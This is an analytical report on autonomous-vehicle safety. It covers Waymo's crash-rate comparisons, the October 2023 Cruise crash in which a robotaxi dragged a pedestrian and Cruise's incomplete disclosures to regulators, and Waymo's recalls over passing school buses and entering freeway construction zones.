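Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to report a statistically significant result for deaths. It offers indirect evidence from simulations of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. This is encouraging, but Waymo was testing its own software, and the simulations can't reveal kinds of fatal crash that only a driverless car would cause.

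### How far the strongest claim holds

Waymo's data leave little doubt that its cars have fewer injury crashes per mile than the average driver in the same places. The company calls the data "unequivocal" and says that at least 841 people avoided injuries. That number is much less certain, and it falls to about 514 without the correction for unreported crashes.

The estimate also assumes that people would have driven the same distance as Waymo's cars. Robotaxis often drive away empty after a trip, unlike private cars, so some of Waymo's miles would never have been driven. Waymo replies that it would have to increase overall driving by more than 80% to cause a net rise in crashes. That threshold is too low. If Waymo's injury crash rate is 82% lower than human drivers', it would have to drive more than five miles for each human mile it replaced before injury crashes rose.

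Another objection is that average human driving is a poor standard. Streetsblog (2026) called the human bar "way too low" in its headline on the IIHS results. Teoh and colleagues also point out that the average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, and that beating it doesn't make a fleet "safe". Even if leaving out the worst drivers cut the human injury rate in half, Waymo's rate would still be about 64% lower.

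Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note that Waymo's cars drive only on city roads the company has already mapped. Waymo's published comparison also leaves out freeways, because its freeway mileage is still small. The comparison therefore cannot show whether the cars are safe in freeway construction zones, which led to one of the company's 2026 recalls.

### One rate for the cars and their remote staff

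Waymo's crash rate includes the effects of everything its remote agents did. The rate is lower if an agent's advice prevents a crash and higher if a wrong answer causes one. This measure fits well with Koopman's view that the robotaxi and its remote assistant should be acceptably safe together, because it captures the combined risk, which is what matters to passengers and pedestrians.

But the combined rate can't show how much the agents contribute. Suppose one fleet would have had 200 injury crashes without remote help, and its agents prevented 18. Another would have had 1,000, and its agents prevented 818. Both would report 182 crashes. The first fleet could probably manage a shortage of agents, but the second would become far more dangerous.

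The federal crash data don't help separate the two. Waymo enters "none" for the type of operator when nobody is driving, even though it uses remote assistance. Cruise used to enter "remote". Teoh and colleagues note that the "remote" category doesn't distinguish a person who gives advice from one who steers. Waymo credits remote assistance with helping it expand safely, but has published no estimate of how many crashes its agents prevent.

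Waymo could estimate how often its remote agents prevent crashes. It could replay a random sample of past requests from its cars in simulation, leave out the agent's answer, and count how often the car would have crashed. A low count would suggest that the agents mainly keep traffic moving, while a high one would mean that staffing is a serious safety matter. The simulated pedestrians and drivers would have to behave realistically, but Waymo already relies on simulation in its case for removing the human driver.

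A crash rate also misses dangerous behavior that doesn't end in a crash. Texas officials counted at least 19 illegal passes of school buses by Waymo cars, and these added nothing to the company's injury rate because no car hit a child. If one such pass in 1,000 injured a child, a fleet would have a 98% chance of making 19 without an injury. The stalls that held up emergency crews in San Francisco added nothing either. Waymo's comparison also excludes crashes between two other vehicles that its car caused without touching either, because police records don't count an untouched vehicle as part of a crash. Excluding them keeps the comparison fair but hides some of the harm.

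## The Cruise crash of October 2023 and its incomplete disclosure

On October 2, 2023, a Cruise robotaxi hit a pedestrian in San Francisco in a crash that another driver started. A crash-rate study would count this as one injury crash. The main consequences came from what the car did in the nine seconds after it hit her and from what Cruise told regulators over the next month.

The fullest account is a report that Cruise (2024) filed with the CPUC in January 2024. The law firm Quinn Emanuel wrote it for Cruise and its majority owner, General Motors (GM), after collecting more than 205,000 documents and interviewing 88 current and former employees and contractors. An annex by the engineering firm Exponent reconstructs the crash, but much of the technical detail is blacked out. Quinn Emanuel didn't interview any regulators, and some of the staff who had seen the most declined to talk or didn't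 reply.

### Nine seconds

Shortly before 9:30 p.m., the Cruise car, which had no passengers, stopped beside a Nissan at a red light. When the light turned green, both drove across Market Street. A woman was crossing their road on the far side of Market Street against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She had cleared the Cruise car's lane and paused in the Nissan's when the Nissan hit her at about 22 mph. The driver did not brake before hitting her, and then fled.

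Exponent timed the events from the moment the Cruise car hit her:

| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the woman; the Cruise car is traveling at 17.6 mph |
| −1.2 | She comes off the Nissan |
| −0.8 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car begins to brake and steer right, at 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her at 18.6 mph |
| +0.2 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
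| +1.8 | It stops for less than a tenth of a second, then drives on |
| +5.8 | The software detects a mismatch between the wheels and orders an immediate stop |
| +8.8 | The car stops for good, having dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph |

Firefighters needed heavy rescue tools to free her.

When it released the report, Cruise wrote that its car "unavoidably" struck the woman. Exponent is more cautious, and its figures suggest that the car could have avoided her. It calculated that the car would have stopped in time if it had begun to brake 0.78 seconds before the impact. She landed in its lane at just that moment, so a car that waited for her to appear there had no time left to react. But the Nissan had hit her much earlier:

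2.9 − 0.78 = 2.1

The Cruise car therefore had about 2.1 seconds to respond to a collision in the next lane, but it sped up. Exponent writes that the impact may have been unavoidable even if the ADS had reacted to the Nissan's collision, which is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own calculation.

The comparison with human drivers has a similar flaw, because it leaves out the extra time a braking car takes to reach the person in front of it. Exponent allows a driver two to three seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night and another 1.1 to 1.2 seconds to stop, which adds up to more than the 2.9 seconds available. But a driver who reacted in two seconds would have started to brake 0.9 seconds before the impact, just early enough to avoid hitting her by Exponent's own figure. Drivers who reacted more slowly would have hit her, some of them at a lower speed.

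The ADS had tracked both the woman and the Nissan and predicted paths for them that were consistent with a collision. But when planning its own route, it checked only whether either of them would get in its way, not what might happen if they hit each other. Koopman's *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) concludes that a robotaxi must recognize and respond to a crash near it. A retired industry executive told the software engineer Dan Luu, who published detailed notes on the report, that most people who noticed the first collision would have come to a complete stop. Luu guessed that most would have slowed down.

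### Why the car drove on

After a collision, Cruise's software estimated how severe it was, partly from what the car had hit and which side had taken the impact. The car then made an emergency stop if the collision was rated severe, or pulled over in the outermost lane, away from traffic, if it was rated milder.

The software located the impact using its last tracking data from before the collision. At that point the woman was lying so close to the front of the car that its lidar (laser) sensors could detect only her raised leg, which was bent toward the next lane. The software placed her beside the car, recorded a side impact and directed the car to pull over.

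The car had stopped in the outermost lane, where it was supposed to go, but a second error made it move again. Cruise's map labeled the edge of that lane incorrectly, so the software rejected the location and the car set off to find another. With a correct map, the car would probably have stayed where it was despite misjudging the collision.

Her feet and lower legs were visible to a camera on the car's left side the whole time. The ADS briefly detected her legs but never classified or tracked them. The car could have continued for up to 100 feet while looking for a place to stop. It was lucky that it stopped after 20, since the software had not recognized that anyone was underneath. It stopped because the left rear wheel was turning at a different rate from the others, which the software treated as a fault in the car. Vogt reportedly told colleagues the next day that it was good the car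 had stopped when it did.

Jeff Bleich, Cruise's chief legal officer, believed the DMV's main concern was that the car had failed to tell a person from an object. Exponent found that this failure did not affect what the car did after the impact, because the software treated anything other than a vehicle as a possible person. Better pedestrian recognition alone would not have fixed the problem, but a stricter rule would have, such as keeping the car still after it hits anything that might be a person until someone has looked. Koopman criticizes Cruise's automated response as too aggressive and argues that reaching a minimal risk condition is an inadequate strategy in a situation this complicated.

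Pulling over is often sensible because a car that stays in a traffic lane can cause a second crash or block an ambulance, but the risk of driving over someone is greater. Exponent concluded that an alert human driver would have noticed the impact and investigated before moving. Cruise later told NHTSA it had developed an update that would have kept the car stationary.

### What the remote agents saw

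Remote assistance could not have prevented the car from dragging the pedestrian. The car paused for less than a tenth of a second, and Cruise had designed it to pull over without human approval. It would have been moving again before a remote agent could understand the scene.

At the time of the collision, the car sent a three-second video with sound to Cruise's remote assistance center in Arizona, along with data on its movement. When Cruise interviewed the remote agents on October 10 and 12, one recalled seeing the woman "flung onto hood of AV" and said that "you could see and hear the bumps". Another said the car "was already pulling over to the side". Quinn Emanuel learned of these two agents only after Cruise's layoffs that December. One declined an interview and the other didn't respond. As Fortune (2024) notes, the investigation never established exactly what the remote team saw.

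Cruise's own accounts also conflict. Its chief operating officer, Gil West, wrote the next morning that the car had moved before an agent connected. On October 16, Cruise told the DMV that an agent was connected when the car moved but gave no input until after the final stop.

At 9:37 p.m., an agent began speaking through the car to the emergency crews, who asked that the car stay in place. Cruise had no procedure for passing the agents' observations to the people who would brief regulators, and it waited eight days to interview the agents.

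### How the news spread inside Cruise

One of the contractors Cruise sent to the scene took more than 100 photos and videos. He saw blood and skin two to three car lengths from where the car finally stopped. Cruise told him to bring his phone in rather than post the images in the usual Slack channel. He believes Cruise did this to protect the woman's privacy. The images reached Cruise's incident database at 2:23 a.m.

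More than 200 employees joined a virtual "war room". Early news stories had blamed the Cruise car and had not mentioned the Nissan, and Cruise's leaders concentrated on correcting them. Vogt made a four-second clip that showed only the Nissan hitting the woman. David Estrada, who led government affairs, wanted to show it to regulators first, to "establish clear fault of human driver". There is no evidence that anyone at Cruise did so.

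The full video, 45 seconds from nine cameras, was ready at 2:14 a.m. and showed the car dragging the pedestrian. Cruise's system didn't notify anyone until all of the car's other data had been processed, so nobody posted the video in the war room until 6:28.

Matt Wood, the director of systems integrity, found out sooner from the remote assistance session data. At 3:45 a.m., when the data had been at the remote center for more than six hours, he wrote to a channel with 77 members that the car had driven on for another one or two car lengths. A colleague asked whether the pedestrian was under the car at the time, and Wood replied, "I believe so".

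Wood's finding came up at a 6:00 crisis meeting attended by more than 100 people. West told Vogt and five other leaders about the extra movement at 6:25, and senior leaders discussed the dragging at 6:45. According to the messages Luu transcribed, Vogt answered West by suggesting a simulation of what a Cruise car would have done in the Nissan's position, which he thought might be "quite powerful".

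Around midday, engineers asked whether Cruise should ground its fleet until it had a fix. Vogt and West said no, and Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case". Cruise's driverless cars therefore stayed on the road with the same fault for about three more weeks. Regulators who didn't know about the dragging could not question that decision.

### What reporters heard

At 12:16 a.m. on October 3, the communications team drafted a statement for reporters saying that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian". This was an honest mistake at the time. After the 6:45 meeting, senior members of the team knew the statement was false, but Cruise kept giving it to reporters that day. CNBC and ABC News were among the outlets that published it.

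The leaders had discussed a correction and rejected it because they thought editing their statement would damage their credibility. One employee wrote that they leaned toward not sharing the facts "unless we're backed into a corner". Staff also kept showing reporters a 21-second video that ended at the impact.

Aaron Peskin, the president of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, told a Forbes reporter about the dragging, and the reporter asked Cruise about it on October 5. Cruise did not answer, and on October 6 Forbes published what seems to be the first public report of the dragging. Cruise did not delete the false line from its press material until October 13, when one of its lawyers objected.

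Cruise's head of communications, Aaron McLear, argued that the company had "no obligation to share anything with the press". Even if that is right, it doesn't excuse telling reporters something Cruise knew was untrue.

### What Cruise told each authority

Wood presented the video at all four briefings on October 3. The other main figures are Alicia Fenrick, the deputy general counsel; Prashanthi Raman, a vice president for government affairs; and Jose Alvarado, who dealt with the CPUC.

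| Date | Audience | Who at Cruise knew | What Cruise said or showed | What it left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 3, 10:05 a.m. | Mayor's transportation adviser | Wood; Raman says she did not | The full video, twice, over a bad connection | Any explanation of the movement or dragging |
| October 3, 10:30 a.m. | NHTSA | Wood, Fenrick and others | A summary, and the full video, which kept cutting out | The movement and dragging |
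| October 3, 11:30 a.m. | DMV and Highway Patrol | Wood and Fenrick; Bleich says he did not | The full video, by most Cruise accounts, over a bad connection | Any explanation of the dragging |
| October 3, about 12:30 p.m. | CPUC, by telephone | Unclear whether Alvarado did | Approved talking points | The movement and dragging |
| October 3, 2:37 p.m. | NHTSA, one-day report | Fenrick, who approved it; the paralegal who wrote it says he did not | A written account ending with the impact and its aftermath | The movement and dragging |
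| October 3, 3:30 p.m. | City transportation, police and fire officials | Wood; two of the four staff had not seen the video | The full video, several times, and answers to questions | Nothing, once officials asked |
| October 10 | NHTSA, ten-day report | No supervisor reviewed it | "No updates" and the same account | The movement and dragging |
| October 13 | DMV | Wood and the government affairs team | A nine-minute video from six cameras, then the full video | The clearest camera angles, until the DMV objected |
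| October 19 | CPUC, written answers | Widely known by then | The full video, and a statement that the car pulled out of its lane | Any written mention of the dragging |
| November 3 | NHTSA, thirty-day report | Bleich and GM | That the car had pulled "the individual forward" | Little of substance |

Cruise let "the video speak for itself" and waited for questions. According to notes from a meeting to prepare for NHTSA, Fenrick called the car's second movement the "biggest issue candidly". Wood had an explanation ready in case anyone asked. The notes also show a plan for Fenrick to say that Cruise had "not identified a fault in AV response".

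The video kept freezing or going blank because Wood's home computer had a poor connection. Wood paused it after the impact to take questions and did not restart it. NHTSA had asked in advance whether the ADS or a remote agent could tell that the woman was trapped. When an official repeated the question, Wood answered yes for both. The answer was badly misleading about the ADS, which had never recognized her under the car.

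Either Wood or a NHTSA official also remarked at the meeting that the worst thing a car could do with someone under it was to drive on. Quinn Emanuel thinks the remark was about the rescue. Nobody from Cruise mentioned that its car had driven on with the pedestrian underneath.

Accounts still differ on whether the DMV saw the full video an hour later. The department says the footage ended when the car first stopped. Most of the Cruise staff present say Wood played the whole video, but one shares the DMV's recollection, and a search of Wood's computer did not resolve the question. Some Cruise staff also said that shocked officials had looked away. The CPUC and Cruise also disagree over whether Alvarado offered to show the video to the CPUC's analyst.

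The connection worked during the afternoon meeting with city officials, so the meeting was a fair test of Cruise's approach. The officials noticed the movement, asked to see the video again and asked whether the car was moving "with the woman underneath it". Cruise confirmed that it was. A Cruise employee who was seeing the video for the first time described the movement as a "jolt of lightning".

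The video could inform people who were able to watch it properly. By noon on October 3, however, Cruise knew that NHTSA had not done so and had good reason to doubt that the DMV had. Cruise sent each agency a copy only after the agency asked for one. NHTSA got its copy at 1:40 p.m. that day, the DMV ten days later, and the CPUC sixteen days later. A short email from Cruise on October 3 could have told all three what the video showed.

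On October 10, the DMV asked for video from nine camera views. Wood's compilation had only six and left out the low front angles that best showed the impact and the dragging. A DMV official immediately asked where the nine-camera view was. Cruise had technical reasons for the format, and it uploaded the full video soon after the meeting. But officials who already suspected that Cruise had misled them had little reason to believe the omission was accidental.

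### The written report

The clearest omission is in the report that Cruise filed with NHTSA on the afternoon of October 3, because a failing connection can't explain it. NHTSA's instructions asked for "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details".

A paralegal wrote the draft and sent it to managing counsel Andrew Rubenstein, Fenrick and a communications director. They made small changes. They wrote that the Nissan had "deflected" the woman in front of the Cruise car rather than "launched" her, and they cut a sentence about the lack of damage to the Cruise car. Nobody suggested adding that the car had dragged her. Rubenstein had been at the NHTSA meeting and had told a colleague afterward that the video cut out before the car "started moving again".

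Some Cruise staff later said they thought the report only had to notify NHTSA that a crash had occurred. The word "post-crash" makes that reading hard to defend. The employee who had set up Cruise's reporting system, who was on vacation at the time, also disagreed with it.

For the ten-day report, the paralegal asked colleagues for any updates, "in particular" on the woman's condition. Someone who worked with the police replied "unfortunately no", meaning only that there was no news of her condition. The paralegal took this to mean there were no updates at all, checked the incident database and filed the original account again, four days after Forbes had reported the dragging.

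Bleich ordered a fuller thirty-day report after GM pressed for it. Rubenstein thought the change was unnecessary because Cruise was about to describe the movement in its recall report. Cruise filed the recall report on November 2 and the thirty-day report a day later, so NHTSA waited a month for a written account of the most serious part of the crash.

### Mistake or intent

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, bad judgment, weak coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and said that "there was no captain of the ship". But it found that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead. The firm considered it implausible that Cruise would hide the video from the DMV while giving it to NHTSA the same day. Before the NHTSA briefing, Cruise's team had also chosen the full video over a shorter one to avoid being accused of "hiding the ball".

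In November 2024, Cruise admitted giving NHTSA a false record "with the intent to impede, obstruct, or influence" the investigation of the crash, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. The admission was part of a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors hold back from pursuing a charge as long as the company keeps to agreed terms.

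The two accounts overlap more than they seem to. Prosecutors accepted that technical difficulties had interrupted the video and based the charge on the written report. A company may also have reasons to accept a charge rather than fight it at trial. Still, Quinn Emanuel's finding is too generous to Cruise about the written report. According to Luu's transcription, Fenrick wrote at 12:13 p.m., just after the DMV briefing, that her bigger concern was that "no regulator has really clued in that we moved". That sounds like worry rather than a plan to deceive, but more than two hours later Cruise filed a report that she had approved and that omitted the movement.

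Investigators also heard secondhand accounts of relief, including one from an employee who said a colleague from the DMV briefing had said Cruise was "kind of lucky they didn't ask". Quinn Emanuel is right that relief after the meeting doesn't prove Cruise had planned to withhold the information. But the evidence shows that two of the lawyers who reviewed the report knew of the movement, and knew or suspected that regulators had missed it. Poor coordination doesn't explain why those lawyers stayed silent, though it may explain why the paralegal didn't know of the movement.

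Luu argues that the conduct Quinn Emanuel condemns is normal in technology companies, and probably more open than that of most large ones. He contrasts this with safety-critical industries. The technology industry's norms may well explain why staff thought it normal to answer only the questions regulators asked. But Cruise was running heavy vehicles among pedestrians, under rules that required it to disclose the facts without being asked.

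### Penalties and the end of Cruise

On October 24, 2023, the California DMV indefinitely suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and commercial deployment (*DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023). In its order on the testing permit, the department cited both the car's behavior and Cruise's failure to disclose it (California DMV, 2023). The department wrote in the order that it had learned of the second movement from another government agency. Cruise could still test with safety drivers, according to CBS News' *California DMV suspends permits for Cruise driverless robotaxis*.

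That morning, Vogt published a blog post that described the dragging but claimed that Cruise had "proactively shared information" with its regulators, "including the full video". In December, the CPUC cited this claim when it ordered Cruise to explain why it should not face penalties. Fortune (2024) reported that the fine could reach $1.5 million and that Cruise had offered $75,000.

| Date | Authority | Outcome | Payment |
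|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | DMV | Two permits suspended | None |
| June 2024 | CPUC | Settlement | $112,500 |
| September 2024 | NHTSA | Consent order | $1,500,000 |
| November 2024 | Justice Department | Deferred prosecution agreement | $500,000 |

The payments total $2,112,500. The CPUC settlement, which Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash* also reports, was 7.5% of the possible maximum. The Securities and Exchange Commission had also opened an investigation, according to Smart Cities Dive.

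Cruise reviewed its earlier crash reports and amended four of them to add details about the role of the automated driving system, so incomplete reporting was probably not limited to the October crash. In addition to a financial penalty, its consent order with NHTSA required a corrective plan and quarterly meetings, and ran for two years with an optional third, according to the Products Liability Law Reporter.

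The three-year agreement with the Justice Department required a safety compliance program with annual reports. The U.S. Attorney's Office said it took into account that Cruise had cooperated, published its internal investigation and parted with the employees it held responsible.

Cruise stopped driverless service in all its markets within days of the suspension, and in November 2023 it recalled 950 systems. Vogt resigned that month. By January, 11 employees who were directly or indirectly involved in the briefings had left, and Cruise had cut 24% of its staff.

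On December 10, 2024, GM announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxis, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the service. GM had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, so the fines can have had little to do with the decision. The suspension probably mattered much more, because it kept Cruise's driverless cars off California's roads while Waymo expanded. It is impossible to say whether a frank account on October 3 would have saved the company. The DMV might have suspended the permits sooner on safety grounds alone, but Cruise would then have had only a software fault to fix.

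### What would have exposed the omission sooner

A rule requiring companies to send regulators the complete recording would have helped most. It could cover every camera, from a minute before the first impact until someone disables the vehicle, with a deadline of one day. The DMV requested nearly this on October 10. The full video existed less than five hours after the crash, and NHTSA learned of the dragging by watching its copy. Such a rule doesn't depend on a company's candor or on anyone's home internet connection. Regulators would have to watch the recordings and protect the privacy of injured people, but this is practical because few crashes involve pedestrians.

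NHTSA could easily make its crash form more precise by asking whether the vehicle moved after its first stop, how far, and whether anyone was under it or touching it. Cruise's lawyers could argue about what "post-crash details" meant, but they could not have misread these questions. The paralegal would also have had to ask an engineer for the answers.

Regulators could also require companies to keep the data from the remote assistance session and submit it with the report. Wood discovered the dragging from that data before anyone had posted the full video. Even a rule requiring companies to interview their remote agents within a day would have revealed that one of them remembered bumps. Such evidence would be especially useful when the cameras miss something or people dispute what an agent told the car to do.

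City police and fire officials knew about the dragging by the late afternoon of October 3. The DMV could have learned of it that evening if city, state and federal agencies had routinely compared what they knew. Comparison would have worked in this case because Cruise showed the same video to different audiences, and only some of them learned of the dragging. It would not help if a company gave every agency the same incomplete account.

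Quinn Emanuel recommended that a regulatory lawyer and either a senior engineer or chief safety officer approve every crash report. That is sensible, but a lawyer who knew of the dragging had approved the report on this crash. Requiring approval would be a better safeguard if the signer also had to declare that the report contained every material fact they knew.

Short reporting deadlines help only if the reports are complete, but an omission can do more harm when the deadline is longer. Under the five-day deadline that has applied since 2025, Cruise's first report would have been due on October 7, the day after the Forbes article.

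## Investigations, recalls and permit restrictions

Even when a company reports a fault fully, someone has to make sure it gets fixed. Since September 2025, Waymo's cars have passed school buses that were loading or unloading children and have driven into closed freeway lanes. Waymo updated its software in response to each fault and seemed to have fixed it, but its cars went on to make similar mistakes.

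### Passing school buses

On September 22, 2025, a driverless Waymo came out of a side street in Atlanta and encountered a school bus with its red lights flashing. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, near children getting off, and past the extended stop arm on the other side. Wessling (2025) reports in *Waymo recalls robotaxi software after school bus safety failures* that WXIA-TV aired a video of a Waymo passing a bus in the city that month. NHTSA learned of the incident from the news. In the notice that opened its investigation, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the agency wrote that similar earlier incidents were likely because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

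Waymo traces the fault to an incident on the same day, which it found through its own monitoring. One of its cars slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then drove on while the stop arm was still out. NHTSA wrote that the Atlanta car had stopped, so these may be two different incidents.

A software update led Waymo cars to drive past school buses they had been waiting for, according to Waymo's recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo had designed its cars not to hold up buses and other priority vehicles. The update, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. The software could then treat a waiting car as blocking the school bus, and drive the car past to clear the road.

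| Date | Event | Who found the problem or acted |
|---|---|---|
| September 22, 2025 | A Waymo drives around a bus in Atlanta | The press |
| September 22 | A Waymo slows for a bus, then drives on | Waymo's monitoring |
| October 17 | NHTSA opens its investigation | NHTSA, after a media report |
| October | Engineers identify the fault | Waymo |
| November 5–17 | Waymo updates every affected car | Waymo |
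| By November 24 | Austin's schools document 19 passes | School district |
| December 10 | Waymo files a recall of 3,067 vehicles | Waymo, after a question from NHTSA |
| January 12 and 14, 2026 | Cars pass two more buses in Austin | Probably the school district; the NTSB investigates |
| November 6 | NHTSA opens a recall query | NHTSA |

In one of the 19 Austin incidents, a Waymo stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street, according to Claims Journal. Atlanta's schools recorded six more violations. The Austin district asked Waymo to stop operating when children usually board and leave their buses.

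NHTSA then took up the district's letter. On November 24, Tanya Topka, the head of its defects office, emailed Waymo to ask whether it would pause, whether it had a fix, and whether it planned to file a recall (Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo had finished installing its fix a week earlier but had not filed a recall. Its Safety Board decided on one eight days after the email. Waymo had been assessing the risk since October 30, so it might have filed anyway, but the timing suggests that the email helped prompt the recall. The company refused to pause, saying it believed its recent fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

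### How a software recall works

Manufacturers usually start recalls themselves. At Waymo, a Field Safety Committee reviews incidents and can restrict the fleet or order an urgent update, while the Safety Board decides whether to hold a recall. The company then sends NHTSA a report on the defect, its history, the number of vehicles and the remedy. NHTSA publishes the report, gives it a number and asks for any missing information. In 2026, Waymo recalled its cars over flooded roads with only a temporary remedy, and NHTSA required an amended report describing the permanent one. The agency does not test new software before a company installs it.

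The recall process was designed for cars that customers own. The manufacturer writes to the owners, who take their cars to a garage, though some never do. Manufacturers therefore have to file eight quarterly progress reports and then three annual ones, which mainly track how many vehicles have been repaired. NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) repeats this schedule to Waymo. Waymo owns its whole fleet and can update it in days, so it soon repairs 100% of its vehicles, and later progress reports add little information.

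A recall doesn't necessarily take any cars off the road. Waymo's December recall covered 3,067 robotaxis but removed none from the road, because they all had the new software already. Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026) incorrectly states that the recall removed them. In May 2025, Waymo also recalled 1,212 vehicles that might hit chains and gates, though it had already repaired them all by December 26, 2024, according to NHTSA (2025).

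Waymo is right to install an update before it finishes the recall paperwork, because waiting would leave a known fault on the road. But "fixed before the recall was filed" means only that every car had the new software, and doesn't show how the cars behaved afterward. Waymo said it had validated the update first, which should catch failures in situations its engineers already knew about. However, it had presumably also tested the August update, which created the fault.

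Before Waymo filed its recall, Austin's schools recorded five violations in November and another on December 1, according to CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school-bus passings in Texas*. Some of the November cars may not yet have received the update, but the December car should have had it for at least two weeks. In the filing, Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, the last from November 14, so it either attributed the December incident to another cause or had received no citation for it.

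An update can fix the fault that a recall describes while the cars continue to pass school buses for other reasons. In the January 12 incident, the car drove on after a remote agent wrongly told it that the bus had no active signals. An update that stops cars from trying to avoid blocking a bus would not have corrected the agent's error.

### Most of the incidents came after the fix

On November 6, 2026, almost a year after Waymo finished the update, NHTSA closed its first investigation and opened a recall query, RQ26006, into 2,895 vehicles. *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a Bot Mutiny blog post, quotes NHTSA's statement in the opening document that "a majority" of the incidents the agency had identified happened after November 17, 2025. NHTSA will examine whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents, and could then press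 for a new or larger recall.

The word "majority" is less damning than it sounds, because Waymo drove far more after the fix than before it. The faulty software was in wide use for about nine weeks. At two million miles a week, that is 18 million miles. There were about 35 school weeks between the fix and the query. At four million miles a week, Waymo's figure for February, that makes 140 million. If NHTSA counted incidents until the day it opened the query, and people were equally likely to report them throughout, the share of incidents after the fix would mean the following:

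| Share of incidents after the fix | Incidents per mile, compared with before |
|---|---|
| 51% | 87% lower |
| 75% | 61% lower |
| 89% | About the same |
| 95% | More than twice as high |

So a bare majority would be compatible with a large improvement. NHTSA knows the actual share but has marked the total number of incidents as confidential. Even the best row of the table would be disappointing for a defect that Waymo reported as remedied in every car.

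Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" around school buses and had received no citations since March. The lack of citations is decent evidence that its cars now behave better. Austin documented the 19 violations in roughly 14 weeks of school. At that pace, it would have recorded nearly 30 more in the 21 or so school weeks between late March and the query. Not every violation leads to a citation, but if the cars had not improved and the district was still checking its cameras, it would be surprising for Waymo to have received none.

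The reply offers less support for the update Waymo issued in its recall. If the incidents did stop in March, most of those NHTSA counted must have happened in the four months right after that update. Later changes to the software, or to the instructions for remote agents, would have stopped them.

Citations are a poor measure of incidents, since the one Waymo regards as its first led to none. The recorded numbers also vary with what each body counts. Austin's schools documented 19 violations, Waymo tied 12 citations to the software fault, and NHTSA's summary lists eight citations from the Austin district.

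In December 2025, NHTSA told Waymo to state how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus, which would allow a proper incident rate to be calculated (*Information Request ID PE25013-1*, 2025). It also asked how Waymo had learned of each incident and when the car had requested remote help, and it requested all video of the remote assistance. These questions are much better than those on the federal crash form, and NHTSA could ask them even though no car had crashed. But it only asked after opening an investigation, and the answers are not public.

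### Thirteen entries into freeway construction zones

Waymo's amended recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), describes 13 incidents in which Waymo cars drove into freeway construction zones. In Phoenix, one car drove past ramp closure signs into a construction zone on April 11, 2026, and five more did so on April 19. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. The filing also mentions "other events" without describing them, so the total is probably higher.

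It is unclear how Waymo first learned of these incidents, but its passengers noticed them. The Washington Times (2026) reports that Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the Bay Area cars, said it "started freaking out" as it approached a merge. In a video that accompanies CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, a couple said their car had sped through a construction zone with police behind it.

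After the Phoenix incidents, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it tracked closures. It restricted freeway driving again on May 19, the day after the Bay Area incidents. The Safety Board decided on a recall of 3,871 vehicles on June 8. This time Waymo filed before it had a final remedy, and the interim remedy was to keep its cars off freeways as needed. This sequence was safer than in the school bus case, where the cars kept driving near schools while Waymo worked on the software.

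The cars had either failed to recognize the construction zones or given too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. The second explanation resembles the school bus fault, in which the software prioritized not blocking a bus over staying stopped for it. In both cases, the software may have detected what it needed to but ranked two sensible goals in the wrong order, a problem better cameras wouldn't fix.

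The June update was meant to make cars recognize construction zones more reliably, give those zones higher priority, and slow down when they suspected they were in one. Waymo also gave its remote agents more ability to help a car that had entered a zone, though that help is useful only once the software or a person has noticed the mistake.

Waymo began installing the update on June 16 and finished on June 29. It started returning to freeways on June 25, presumably with the cars it had already updated.

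### Eleven more, and the ban

The fix did not stop Waymo's cars from entering closed freeway lanes. They did so eight more times between October 1 and November 6, according to the company's recall documents as Rivers reports them. Three more cars did so on November 9.

The DMV said that three cars had entered restricted zones near Burlingame "on separate occasions", according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis, citing closed freeway*. Waymo's filing, however, dates all three entries to November 9. The filing is the better source for the date because it was made to a federal regulator, though the cars may still have arrived at different times that day. According to Rivers, the next incident happened a day later. A California Highway Patrol car was holding back traffic with a rolling roadblock, known as a traffic break, when a Waymo tried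 to overtake it and briefly drove onto the shoulder.

| Date in 2026 | Known entries | Place | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 11 | 1 | Phoenix | Review from April 20 |
| April 19 | 5 | Phoenix | Waymo restricts freeway driving |
| May 18 | 7 | San Francisco Bay Area | Waymo restricts it again, then files a recall |
| October 1–November 6 | 8 | Not known | Cars still on freeways on November 9 |
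| November 9 | 3 | Near Burlingame | DMV order two days later |

Fifteen of the 24 known entries happened on three days. Waymo's cars run the same software, so when one misreads a closure, the cars behind it will probably misread it too. A human driver who carelessly enters a closed lane makes the next driver more likely to do so only by example. A monitor who noticed the first Waymo's mistake could in principle have kept the rest of the fleet away from that road, so the number of cars that followed is a fair measure of how long it took anyone to notice.

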